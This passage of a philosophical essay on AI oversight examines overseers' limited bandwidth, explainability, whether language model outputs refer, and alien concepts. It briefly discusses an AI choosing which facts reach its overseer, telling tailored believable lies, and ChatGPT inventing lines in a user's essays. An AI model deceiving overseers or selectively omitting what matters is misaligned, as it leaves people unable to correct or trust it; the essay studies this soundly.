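The overseers don't need to close that gap, however. Suppose that only q of the a bits learned each second would change their verdict on anything. While there is a backlog of relevant facts they have not yet heard, it changes by q − c each second:

R(t) = R(0) + (q − c)t.

If q is less than c, the backlog clears after R(0)/(c − q) seconds, and the relevant gap need not grow again, no matter how large a becomes.

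Imagine an AI system that runs a city's water supply and needs an engineer's approval for any change that could affect safety. Suppose the evidence for each decision takes twenty sentences, or about 2,000 bits. At 10 bits a second she can hear it in 200 seconds, and she can decide 144 cases in an eight-hour day. This is true whether the system has a thousand sensors or a billion. (Agreeing on a single question can take far fewer bits than that.)

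But if the system makes 10,000 such changes a day, she can hear the evidence for only about one in seventy. The system can push q above c by doing more, though not just by knowing more, and companies that use AI to save labour will want it to do a lot. The engineer could approve general rules that cover thousands of changes at once, or check a random sample.

Keeping q below c on average is also not enough. If a chemical leaks into a reservoir, a 200-second explanation may take too long, even if nothing else happens all week. And q may rise as the system learns more, because it may discover new dangers that the engineer would want to consider.

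### Who chooses what the overseer hears

The reply works only if the right q bits reach the overseer. The system is usually best placed to choose them because it has all the facts, but it can also leave out the one that matters. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could use its knowledge of human behaviour to tell people highly believable lies, adapting each explanation to its listener's limitations. A faster channel would not solve this problem of trust, because the system could still send only the facts that suited it.

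The overseer could instead ask questions, which can be an efficient way to get information. Zheng and Meister mention the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so twenty are enough to pick out one thing from about a million. An overseer with a list of a million possible faults could also find the right one in about twenty questions, if there is only one and the system answers truthfully.

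A person can only ask about faults she has thought of. A patient whose doctor takes money from a drug company, for example, won't ask about the payments if the possibility hasn't occurred to him. A rule requiring doctors to disclose such payments solves this for every patient, because none of them has to think of the question. AI regulators could require similar disclosures, but only in answer to questions that somebody has already thought of.

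People already rely on others to select information for them, usually successfully. Zheng and Meister suggest that blind people would benefit more from software that describes a scene in words than from implants that send raw images to the eye. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but a person needs only a few of those bits to cross a room. The user has to trust the software to mention hazards such as an open cellar door. She can check some of what it says with a cane or by asking a friend, and she would soon stop using it if it kept leading her into obstacles. Overseers of an advanced AI would have the same kinds of check, but its worst mistakes might not show up soon enough for them to respond.

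### Explanations too long to shorten

Yampolskiy objects that overseers cannot hear everything, and that even a single decision may be impossible to explain to them. He uses *unexplainability* for the limit on what a system can explain both accurately and comprehensibly, and *incomprehensibility* for the limit on how much of a completely accurate explanation people can follow.

He bases his case for unexplainability on the counting argument, which treats an explanation as a compressed copy of everything that went into the decision. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits (000, 001 and so on) but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. If each of the eight were given a shorter code, at least two would have to share one, and nobody could tell which was meant.

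The argument doesn't show that the decisions of AI systems are among the strings that resist shortening. Most such strings look random, and a network trained on a world full of patterns is far from random. Models store as many facts in 8-bit weights as in larger ones, which suggests that the larger weights contain a lot of unused space. This doesn't make the network easier to read, though, and it concerns stored facts rather than exact behaviour. An explanation of one decision can also leave out everything in the network that made no difference to it. If a bank's system automatically refuses anyone under 18, the applicant's age completely explains the refusal.

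Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. He rejects this because the AI would sometimes pass over the best decision, which could also be unsafe. An overseer might still gladly accept that loss. The water engineer, for example, may prefer a slightly wasteful plan that she can check to an ideal one that she can't. How much she would lose depends on the task, and she can't calculate it from a counting argument.

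### Explanations too hard to follow

The arguments for incomprehensibility vary widely in quality, and the best one concerns length. Yampolskiy suggests that a perfect explanation of a decision would prove it was correct, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such proofs can be too long for anyone to read. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, the full proof has to cover 177,147 lines of play. But a sceptical spectator can instead pick whichever defence looks strongest and ask how the chess program would answer it, or have a simple program check every line.

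He also argues that any concept requiring an IQ of 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored above 250. But IQ scores measure how people rank against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, which is so rare that nobody would be expected to reach it. The absence of such scores is therefore not evidence either way about whether any concept requires one.

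Another argument compares people, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that could hold a trillion. This difference matters for anyone who has to do everything in their head. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy accepts that people do better when they can write things down or use computers and narrow AI systems, but he thinks a significant difference would remain. He is probably right that some explanations would still be too much for anyone to follow, but nobody has measured how many, or whether overseers would need them.

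The weakest argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given set of axioms. Yampolskiy matches each AI decision to such a statement and each explanation to a proof, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But he concedes that the matching may not preserve what the decisions are about, and if it doesn't, pairing a decision with an unprovable statement does not show that the decision has no explanation. The record of a network's calculation is also always a proof that the network produced a particular output from a particular input. People may find that record useless, but Gödel's theorem would not be the reason.

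### How complete an explanation an overseer needs

Both theses are about complete explanations, so they are a problem for oversight only if overseers need complete explanations. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the Future of Life Institute, doubted that they do, since adults simplify when they explain their decisions to children, and good parents still look after their children well. Yampolskiy agreed that this could work, but said that anyone who relied on an AI like this would have "just surrendered control to this other agent". He added that as the difference in intelligence grows, simplified explanations leave out a larger share of each decision.

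His reply works against that example. A small child does not oversee her parents. She depends on their goodwill, and if they neglect her, other adults have to step in. But an overseer can be in a much better position than a child without understanding everything. A patient whose doctor gives him a simplified explanation of a drug can still refuse it, ask someone else or stop taking it. How much the doctor leaves out doesn't matter much. She can omit nearly all the chemistry without affecting his choice, but if she omits that the drug is dangerous with the pills he already takes, he may agree to something he would have refused.

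Yampolskiy's more practical worry is that, after a failure, people need accurate explanations to find the cause and prevent it from happening again. Identifying the cause accurately takes much less than a complete explanation. If a diagnostic system has been responding to a smudge left by one hospital's scanner, its makers can clean the scanner and retest the system without explaining every weight. A failure with thousands of small causes would be harder to fix, because removing any one of them might change nothing.

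In the same interview, Yampolskiy asks whether people would have an undo mechanism. An overseer needs to know much less in advance about a change that can be undone. If the water engineer can restore yesterday's settings without harm, she can approve a change after a short explanation and watch what happens. But she needs to know before approving a change if it would permanently contaminate the city's only aquifer.

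## What ties a word to the same thing for an AI and a person

The water engineer also has to trust that she and the system use words for the same things. When it reports a leaking valve, she sends somebody to that valve. If the third premise of the pessimistic argument is right, she can't rely on this, because human words may not pick out what the system has learned. Philosophers were asking how words refer to things long before AI systems used language, and two of their best-known arguments seem to show that nothing about how people use a word settles what it refers to.

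### Rabbits, pumps and valves

In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of a rabbit, and "gavagai" could refer to those instead. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. To point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, the linguist would first have to know which of their words means "the same". If she translates that word as "part of the same rabbit as", she can still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

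Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), proved more generally that it is possible to change what words refer to throughout a language without changing whether any sentence is true or false. Suppose a waterworks contains only a pump, a valve and a tank. The pump feeds the valve, the valve feeds the tank, and the valve leaks. Now suppose every reference shifts one place along.

| Words | Usual reference | Shifted reference |
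|---|---|---|
| "the pump" | the pump | the valve |
| "the valve" | the valve | the tank |
| "the tank" | the tank | the pump |
| "leaks" | applies to the valve | applies to the tank |
| "feeds" | pump to valve, valve to tank | valve to tank, tank to pump |

"The valve leaks" is still true, because "the valve" now refers to the tank and "leaks" now applies to the tank. "The pump leaks" is still false, because "the pump" now refers to the valve and "leaks" no longer applies to the valve. These words make twelve simple sentences, three about leaking and nine about feeding (including odd ones like "The pump feeds the pump"). The same three sentences are true on both readings, and the other nine are false on both.

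The shuffle works for any number of objects. Let π(x) be the object that replaces x. If a name usually refers to r, and a predicate usually applies to the things in a set F, then the sentence combining them is true on the shuffled reading when π(r) is in π(F), which happens exactly when r is in F. A sentence built with "and" or "not" also keeps its truth value, because that depends only on the truth of its parts. "Something leaks" is true on both readings, because on each there is at least one thing that "leaks" applies to.

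Putnam also extended the argument to situations that might have arisen but didn't. Take the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, let "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, let both words keep their usual reference. Where no cat is on a mat, let "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to quarks, which are particles inside atoms. No cherry is ever on a quark, so the sentence is false there, as it should be. The sentence therefore has the right truth value in every possible situation, even though "cat" refers to cherries in many of them.

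Putnam thought it absurd that people might be talking about cherries when they say "cat". PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains that he meant this absurdity to count against metaphysical realism. That view holds, roughly, that the world is so independent of our minds that even a theory perfect by every human standard could be false.

The obvious reply is that "valve" refers to valves because valves, and not tanks, cause people to say it. Putnam answered that this only adds more sentences to the theory, and that someone could shuffle the reference of "cause" too. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that for causes to fix reference, words have to stand in the right causal relation to things, but nobody has to state a theory that says so. Lewis also argued that some groups of things are better candidates for reference than others because their members really are alike.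 Valves, for example, resemble one another in a way that a shuffled assortment of objects does not.

Even if Lewis was wrong, these doubts apply as much between the engineer and her deputy as between the engineer and the machine, so they don't pose a special problem for machines. They are also harmless, because if a shuffle leaves every sentence with its usual truth value, the engineer will still find water under the valve whenever the system truthfully reports that it leaks. A difference in reference would cause her trouble only if it made some sentences true for the system and false for her. The diagnostic system whose word "malignant" may refer to a smudge could be an example. A biopsy would reveal that kind of mismatch, unlike the kind Putnam described, which no test could reveal.

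### How history fixes reference

The leading theory of what fixes a word's reference, at least since the 1980s, is *externalism*. It holds that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, above all the word's history and the other people who use it. Externalism is a theory in *metasemantics*, the study of what makes words mean and refer to what they do.

Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of how names refer. Someone names a baby, other people learn the name from them, and still others learn it from those people, in a chain that may run for centuries. A speaker late in the chain still refers to that same person, whatever he believes about them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) illustrate this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with a student called Luke, who has read a one-sentence article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic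 is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, because the chain that brought him the name leads back to Peano. If Luke's use of "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his text would be true.

Similar reasoning applies to words for substances. In his 1975 essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have believed the same things about what they called "water". But the word would still have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on the other planet, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

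Putnam also noticed how much speakers rely on one another. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he says something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. It refers to them because he uses it for whatever tree the experts call a beech. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Philosophers call the reliance itself *deference*, which is using a word to mean whatever better-informed users mean by it.

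Cappelen and Dever point out that if people had ignored the history of names and refused to let experts correct them, their words would have got their reference in some other way. So externalism may be the right theory of English as people speak it without being the right theory of an AI system's output.

### Whether a language model can join the chain

A language model that learns only from text has never seen a valve or stood under an elm. Some critics infer that its words cannot refer to anything, since it has only the shapes of words, and a word's shape doesn't determine what it refers to. On this view, its output is like a trail left by ants that happens to form an English sentence, which people can read even though the ants haven't said anything.

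Mandelkern and Linzen think the critics have overlooked the implications of externalism. Luke could refer to Peano even though he had never met him, could not have told him from Gödel, and had only one substantial belief about him, which was false. A model trained on the same article is in no worse a position, because the article contains words rather than bare shapes, and the words' histories connect them to things in the world whether or not the reader knows those histories. Whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs, as Luke does and the ants do not, to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it belongs, but they don't claim decisive proof.

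Mandelkern and Linzen consider the objection that speakers must also be able to draw the usual inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree. This is hardly a problem for language models, which are very good at connecting words with other words. The harder objection is that speakers must *intend* their words to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention cannot be very elaborate, because young children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or speech communities. The most one could require is an unspoken intention to use words as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even that intention.

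They finish with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a text screen to connect him to the world. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside, although he has never seen them. This is good evidence that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out and writes to be understood, so the case doesn't show whether something with no intentions could refer.

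### The case that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say that it could not. They accept externalism but argue that speakers' intentions are still needed to decide which meaning a word has on a given occasion. Suppose Sita sees a dark shape, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said is false because she meant the animal, even though her listeners took her to be saying something true.

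They add that, for Kripke, someone who learns the name "Napoleon" from another speaker has to intend to use it for the same man. If he just likes the sound and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he breaks the chain back to the emperor. So a model that merely picks up words from a community has not yet deferred to it.

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has the right intention if her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat", even if she wasn't consciously thinking about what the word means. They argue that a model has nothing comparable. Software first splits the text into fragments, which may not match whole words, and replaces each fragment with a number. The network then learns which numbers tend to follow which. It could learn from protein sequences or brain scans in much the same way, and they argue that nothing inside it records that the numbers stand for words.

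A language model starts with the same representation of "bat" whether the text is about animals or cricket, but its later layers adjust that representation to fit the surrounding words. In 2019, Reif and colleagues found that inside BERT, an early language model from Google, the representations of an ambiguous word such as "die" formed separate clusters for its different senses. A model can therefore distinguish the animal from the cricket bat. This undermines Hattiangadi and Schoubye's technical claim that the representation is the same in both cases, so that nothing inside the model could settle which one its output means. Whether the model intends to refer to either is a separate question, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the finding and still say that it doesn't.

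Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from text that is, on their view, meaningless. They argue that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the output as if a competent speaker had produced it. A model asked whether any mammals can fly may print that a bat can. A reader assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, since the answer would otherwise be absurd, and forms a true belief. For the water engineer, ersatz meaning may be good enough. If reports of leaks usually match real leaks when she reads them in the ordinary way, she can repair the valve without settling whether the reports mean anything. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the reports are not testimony, and she should treat them like gauge readings, which can be accurate or inaccurate but not honest or dishonest.

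### Meaning without intention

Several philosophers deny that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think social conventions and the mechanics of language use can give words their meaning.

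One of their examples is a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse gives a patient a test at four o'clock, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because the words had a public meaning that differed from what he had in mind. The chatbot's case is not quite the same, since the doctor did intend to say something, just not to her. The example shows that words can mean something other than what their writer intended, but a sceptic can still deny that words can have meaning with no intention behind them.

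Stone and Stojnić are more persuasive about what it takes to criticise a chatbot. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it praised lines that she had never written. To say that it made them up, one has to take its words to be about her essays, and false. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the words are false on the reading people naturally give them, but overseers would then have to phrase every complaint about a false report in the same roundabout way.)

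Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, go further and defend what they call pure externalism, the view that even people don't need to defer to anyone to share the content of their words. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) applies a similar externalism to AI systems. It proposes that a system can refer to an object if that object is the main causal source of a body of information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of what a model has read under that name is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, the model would apparently be talking about Ali even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

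The proposal also makes the smudged scanner harder to interpret. Doctors used the word "malignant" for cancer when they labelled the training scans, but the system may use it mainly because of the smudge. An externalist who stresses the word's history will say the system is making false claims about cancer, while one who stresses causes inside the system may say it is making true claims about a smudge. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, suggests judging language models by theories of what gives language its content, rather than theories of what gives thoughts their content. This favours reading the word as being about cancer, since it belongs to a public language even if nothing in the system corresponds to cancer.

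### Names that the machine invents

A name's history can't always explain what it refers to, because some names don't have a history yet. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) approach this problem by asking how much we can explain by treating a model as something like a photocopier. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to copy it. The copy gets its reference from the original, which Lederman and Mahowald call derivative reference.

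Unlike photocopiers, models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences can still get their meaning from the training data. The words come from that data, and the model combines them intelligibly because the text it learned from was intelligible. A program that picked words at random would occasionally produce a proper sentence by luck, but it would mean no more than the ants' trail.

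Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an argument close to Putnam's shuffle. A language could have the grammar of English and exactly the same patterns of words, but quite different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same text as a model trained on English, so they conclude that it can't be responding to meaning. An externalist can agree that the two models would be identical inside and still say that their words refer to different things, just as the people on Putnam's two planets were alike inside but talked about different liquids.

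The difficulty comes when a model makes up a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction of Thermidor. This is plainly Robespierre, but probably no text in the training data calls him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there.

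Lederman and Mahowald also propose a stricter test, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. No earlier text could have referred to the parts, since the picture did not exist. They expect models can do this, but they assume it for the sake of argument and did not test it systematically.

If the new names do refer, their reference has to come from somewhere. Lederman and Mahowald look for people who might supply it:

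- The people who rated the model's answers during training might have tied its words to the world. But models that have had no such training seem able to invent names too.
- The makers might have intended its words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has ever thought about. But the same model, built only to calculate how probable sentences are, would seem to refer just as well.
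- The user who asked for a new name might have intended it to refer. But a random process could have produced the same request by chance.
- Readers might give the name its reference by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but they think it makes it hard to say why words that the wind writes in sand are meaningless, since readers could understand those as well.

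The alternative is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, whatever happens inside it. On that view, an invented name is evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald say only that anyone who gives this view some credence should become slightly more confident that models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably reject the view, since they think what happens inside the system matters.

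### Gloobish

Readers can identify Marion Starlight because GPT-4 described her in familiar terms. They would have far fewer clues if a system named something people had never noticed. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that sorts things by a feature people have no word for, and they introduce the word "gloobish" for it. They distinguish two ways in which people using the new word could defer to the system for its meaning.

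In *semantic deference*, the deference is part of what the word means. For example, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce a word like this, but they gain little by it. Cappelen and Dever compare it to declaring that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. A person who knows no Greek can then use "iliadic", but she could have done just as well by quoting the Greek.

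In *metasemantic deference*, the system's use of a word determines only which feature the word refers to. If the system is picking out property P, then "gloobish" means P, and the red light isn't part of its meaning. People defer this way when they talk about beeches. Botanists help to fix what "beech" refers to, but the word doesn't mean "tree that botanists call a beech".

The difference could matter a great deal in a safety rule. Suppose a regulator bans gloobish water from the mains, and a software update later makes the red light respond to a different feature. If the rule relies on semantic deference, it now bans different water, although nobody has amended it. If it relies on metasemantic deference, it bans the same water as before, but the light no longer detects that water reliably. An overseer would normally want the second kind of rule, since the first lets the company that runs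 the system change what is banned by updating its software.

Cappelen and Dever warn that metasemantic deference to a machine may not be easy. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their greater knowledge of the subject, and an AI system may not know things in the relevant sense. Human deference may also be the wrong way to acquire meanings from a system whose words get their meaning differently. If its words get their meaning from causal contact between their users, people could learn those meanings by interacting with the system for a while. But if the meanings depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may be unable to learn them, because the system may be unable to take part in those conventions.

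People have sometimes named things they didn't understand without deferring at all. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell noticed an unexplained, regular trace on the paper chart of a radio telescope. She and her colleagues half-jokingly nicknamed its source LGM-1, for "little green men". The name referred to whatever was causing the trace, which turned out to be a spinning neutron star. Engineers could likewise use "gloobish" for whatever in the water makes the light flash. But this works only if the flashes have one main cause. If the light responds to fifty unrelated things, the new word may not refer to anything definite.

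### Referring without understanding

The astronomers could discuss LGM-1 and point telescopes at it for months before anyone knew what it was. Luke can ask a librarian for a book about Peano, and a man who can't recognise a beech can order one from a nursery. Because people can refer to things they know so little about, the pessimistic argument is probably wrong that human words will generally fail to pick out what an AI system has learned. But for the same reason, we can tell very little about what a speaker knows from the fact that they referred to something, since Luke referred to Peano while being wrong about the only thing he thought he knew about him.

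The engineer could use the word "gloobish" to refer to the same property as the system does and still have no idea whether gloobish water is poisonous. The word does let her ask the system whether gloobish water is harmful, though the answer might be false. She could also have the gloobish samples tested in a laboratory, or find out whether people fall ill more often in the towns that drink it.

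## Whether an AI's concepts could be impossible to express in human language

The engineers who borrow the word "gloobish" can hope to find out what it means. But an AI system might also have alien content, meaning things it represents that human language cannot express, either as it stands or in principle. If it does, studying harder won't let overseers know that content, because nobody can know what they cannot represent in thought or language (Hofweber 2021).

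### An unnamed cause and an unreadable map

Cappelen and Dever give two examples of how alien content might arise. In the first, people in some community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records into an AI system, which eventually picks out a crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be an unnoticed disease, which doctors would only have to name. But it may cut across the usual categories, such as disease and violence, so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was.

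Even then, they would know that the system is sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as people do with predicates like "is infected". They could study examples until they learned to recognise the factor, or find a category of their own that comes close.

The second example is a mapmaking system that is free to improve its own methods. It adopts projections that people find unnatural, and then geometries in which the familiar rules about distance don't hold. It combines spatial, temporal and political relations in a single scheme, and each symbol comes to depend on all the others. Eventually nobody can read the maps or even recognise them as maps.

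This shows how a system's representations could become unintelligible to people if nobody kept up with the changes, but it doesn't show that people could never have followed them. If each change to the method came with a rule for converting new maps into old ones, a cartographer could apply the rules from newest to oldest and recover a map she can read. She would lose whatever the old format couldn't represent, and only that part could be alien.

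### Odd predicates, strange grammar and sentences without truth

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three kinds of strangeness in these examples. The mildest is an odd predicate, such as "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for anything that is either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. An emerald we see today is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that nobody digs up until after that date. Eklund thinks there could easily be languages with words like this, including some too odd for people to learn in practice. But he does not call such languages alien, because "grue" works like any other adjective.

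An odd predicate could be possible to state in English, but only in a sentence too long for anyone to write. Suppose a system sorts cases by n yes-or-no features that people have words for. The features have 2ⁿ possible combinations, and any category based on them is a list of the combinations that count. An English speaker can always state that list as "either this combination, or that one, or ...". With three features, there are eight combinations, so eight clauses are always enough. With 300 features, the sentence might need about 10⁹⁰ clauses, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A good concept sometimes shortens the sentence. "Has an odd number of the 300 features" takes only eight words and covers half of all the combinations. But by Yampolskiy's counting argument, most categories have no such shortcut, because there are far more categories than short sentences.

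A stranger kind of language would build sentences from different kinds of parts. English makes simple sentences by joining a name to a predicate, as in "The valve leaks", but perhaps another language could use parts that are neither. Unusual grammar alone wouldn't make a language this different. IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, a popular essay by Eklund, cites a language in a story by Jorge Luis Borges that says "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" instead of "The moon rose above the river". That language relies mainly on verbs, which English also has.

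The strangest kind of language would have no sentences with truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's outputs, if they mean anything, might express constraints on probabilities or rules for updating a running score. People understand language without truth conditions all the time. "Ouch" is neither true nor false, but a listener who turns it into the report "I am in pain" knows enough to help. The instruction "Double the odds of a burst main whenever the pressure drops at night" isn't true or false either, and a water engineer could follow it easily. Eklund thinks a language would be more alien if it described the world, as ordinary statements do, but without truth conditions. Perhaps its sentences would get their meaning from what counts as proving them.

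### Two tests for an alien language

Inventing something that looks like an alien language is easy. Eklund asks whether any such candidate represents anything at all, and whether it is more than superficially alien.

Cappelen and Dever use a character called Alex to show why the first question matters. Alex claims that a pet rock is saying it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that these are human ways of meaning things, and that a rock's meaning comes from the position of its quartz crystals. Nobody should accept this reply, because Alex has not explained how the crystals could make the rock mean one thing rather than another.

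Eklund discusses a more serious candidate, a language from the philosopher Agustín Rayo. Its sentences are strings of names, and each string corresponds to a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. But this correspondence may not be enough for the strings to represent anything, since Alex could also pair each arrangement of crystals with a set of possible worlds. One answer Eklund considers is that a system of symbols represents something only if some thinker could use it to do so. An overseer would have good evidence of such use if an AI system's internal patterns changed with the state of the pipes and altering those patterns changed which valves it closed.

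The second question is harder than it looks, because a language whose sentences might seem very alien can still express familiar meanings. "Socrates Plato" isn't an English sentence, but a language could build its sentences entirely out of names. Its speakers could have a convention that two names side by side mean that the first person is identical to the second, so "Socrates Plato" would mean, falsely, that Socrates is Plato. "Mortal senile wise" could likewise mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

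Conversely, an AI's sentences could look like ordinary English but have an alien structure. Gabe Dupre has argued that deep-learning systems, including language models, probably don't carry out linguistic tasks the way people do. Eklund suggests that, if Dupre is right, their sentences might differ in structure from ours even when they look the same. He calls this speculation, and he accepts that a system with no special faculty for language could still learn to use English sentences with exactly the structure they have for us. He sees less reason to expect human structure in a language that an AI developed for itself.

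Eklund concludes that alien languages are possible. He asks why there couldn't be such languages, and finds none of the arguments against them convincing. He doesn't rely on any particular example, since each one may turn out to be only superficially alien or not a language. This approach is a fair way to decide what is possible, but it doesn't show how likely an AI system is to use such a language.

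### Davidson's argument from translation

In the best-known argument on the other side, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that we cannot make sense of a language we could not translate at all. People who say that others have radically different concepts tend to undermine their own claim. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, thought that Hopi and English embody incompatible pictures of the world, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

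It would be quick, but unconvincing, to declare that anything we can't translate is not a language. Davidson thought this was true but that it needed an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Speaking requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing exactly that.
2. We can hardly attribute such precise beliefs to someone unless we can translate what he says.
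3. So if we could translate nothing that a creature produced, we would have no good grounds for thinking that it was speaking.

Davidson admitted that the second step needed a fuller account of how translation and belief are connected. He also considered a possible counterexample, in which we could translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian was too different from English for us to translate. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. We would have to rely on our translation of what the Saturnian told us, and if it seemed unintelligible, we might suspect that we had misunderstood.

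Partial failures of translation are more realistic. If you see a ketch sail past and your companion admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged where its second mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. Davidson used this case to show that we work out people's meanings and beliefs together, and can do so only by assuming that they agree with us about most things. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

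Children seem to be a counterexample to Davidson's principle. A two-year-old can speak, but she can't translate her parents' discussion of their mortgage into the language she has learned so far. Hernández Iglesias argues similarly in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that the principle conflicts with any explanation of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. He wants to revise the principle without reviving the idea that different cultures live in incomparable worlds.

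The first of Cappelen and Dever's two replies is that we might see that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its own. This is plausible for the falling lifespans, but only because so much else about the system is familiar. We know it is looking for a cause of death, and we can recognise the patients and birds it picks out. Davidson could accept a gap like that, since he argued mainly against the idea that translation could fail completely.

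Their second reply is that Davidson's method may not work on an AI system, because it looks for beliefs, desires or rational action and the system may have none. Davidson could answer that the system is then not speaking a language. But whether or not its internal states count as language, a system that controls a town's water supply could still poison the town if it acts on states its overseer can't interpret.

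### Facts that nobody could state

Thomas Nagel thought there may be facts that people could never conceive of. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he notes that a person whose mental age stays at nine cannot come to understand general relativity, and he then imagines a whole species like this. If one of its members suggested that there were truths they could never grasp, he would be right, even if a critic called the suggestion meaningless. We might stand in the same relation to some more capable mind. Nagel's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks the idea of such a mind is confused. It doesn't show that we are in the same position as the imagined species, since people may have crossed a threshold that the species has not.

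Nagel had argued earlier, in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), that there are facts no human language can state, such as what it feels like to find an insect by sonar. Overseers could usually do without such facts, just as a zoologist can predict where a bat will fly without knowing how its sonar feels.

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, asks whether any truths are beyond what creatures like us could think or say. He has argued elsewhere that there are none, because of how people talk about facts. On his view, someone who says "There is a fact that ..." is summing up sentences of her own language, not describing a collection of things called facts. What she says is true only if at least one of those sentences makes it true. So if there were a fact people cannot express, some sentence of the form "People cannot express the fact that p" would have to be true,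 with an actual sentence in place of p. But the sentence in place of p would express that fact, which is a contradiction. Hofweber (2017) also argues from human language that human minds in particular are central to reality.

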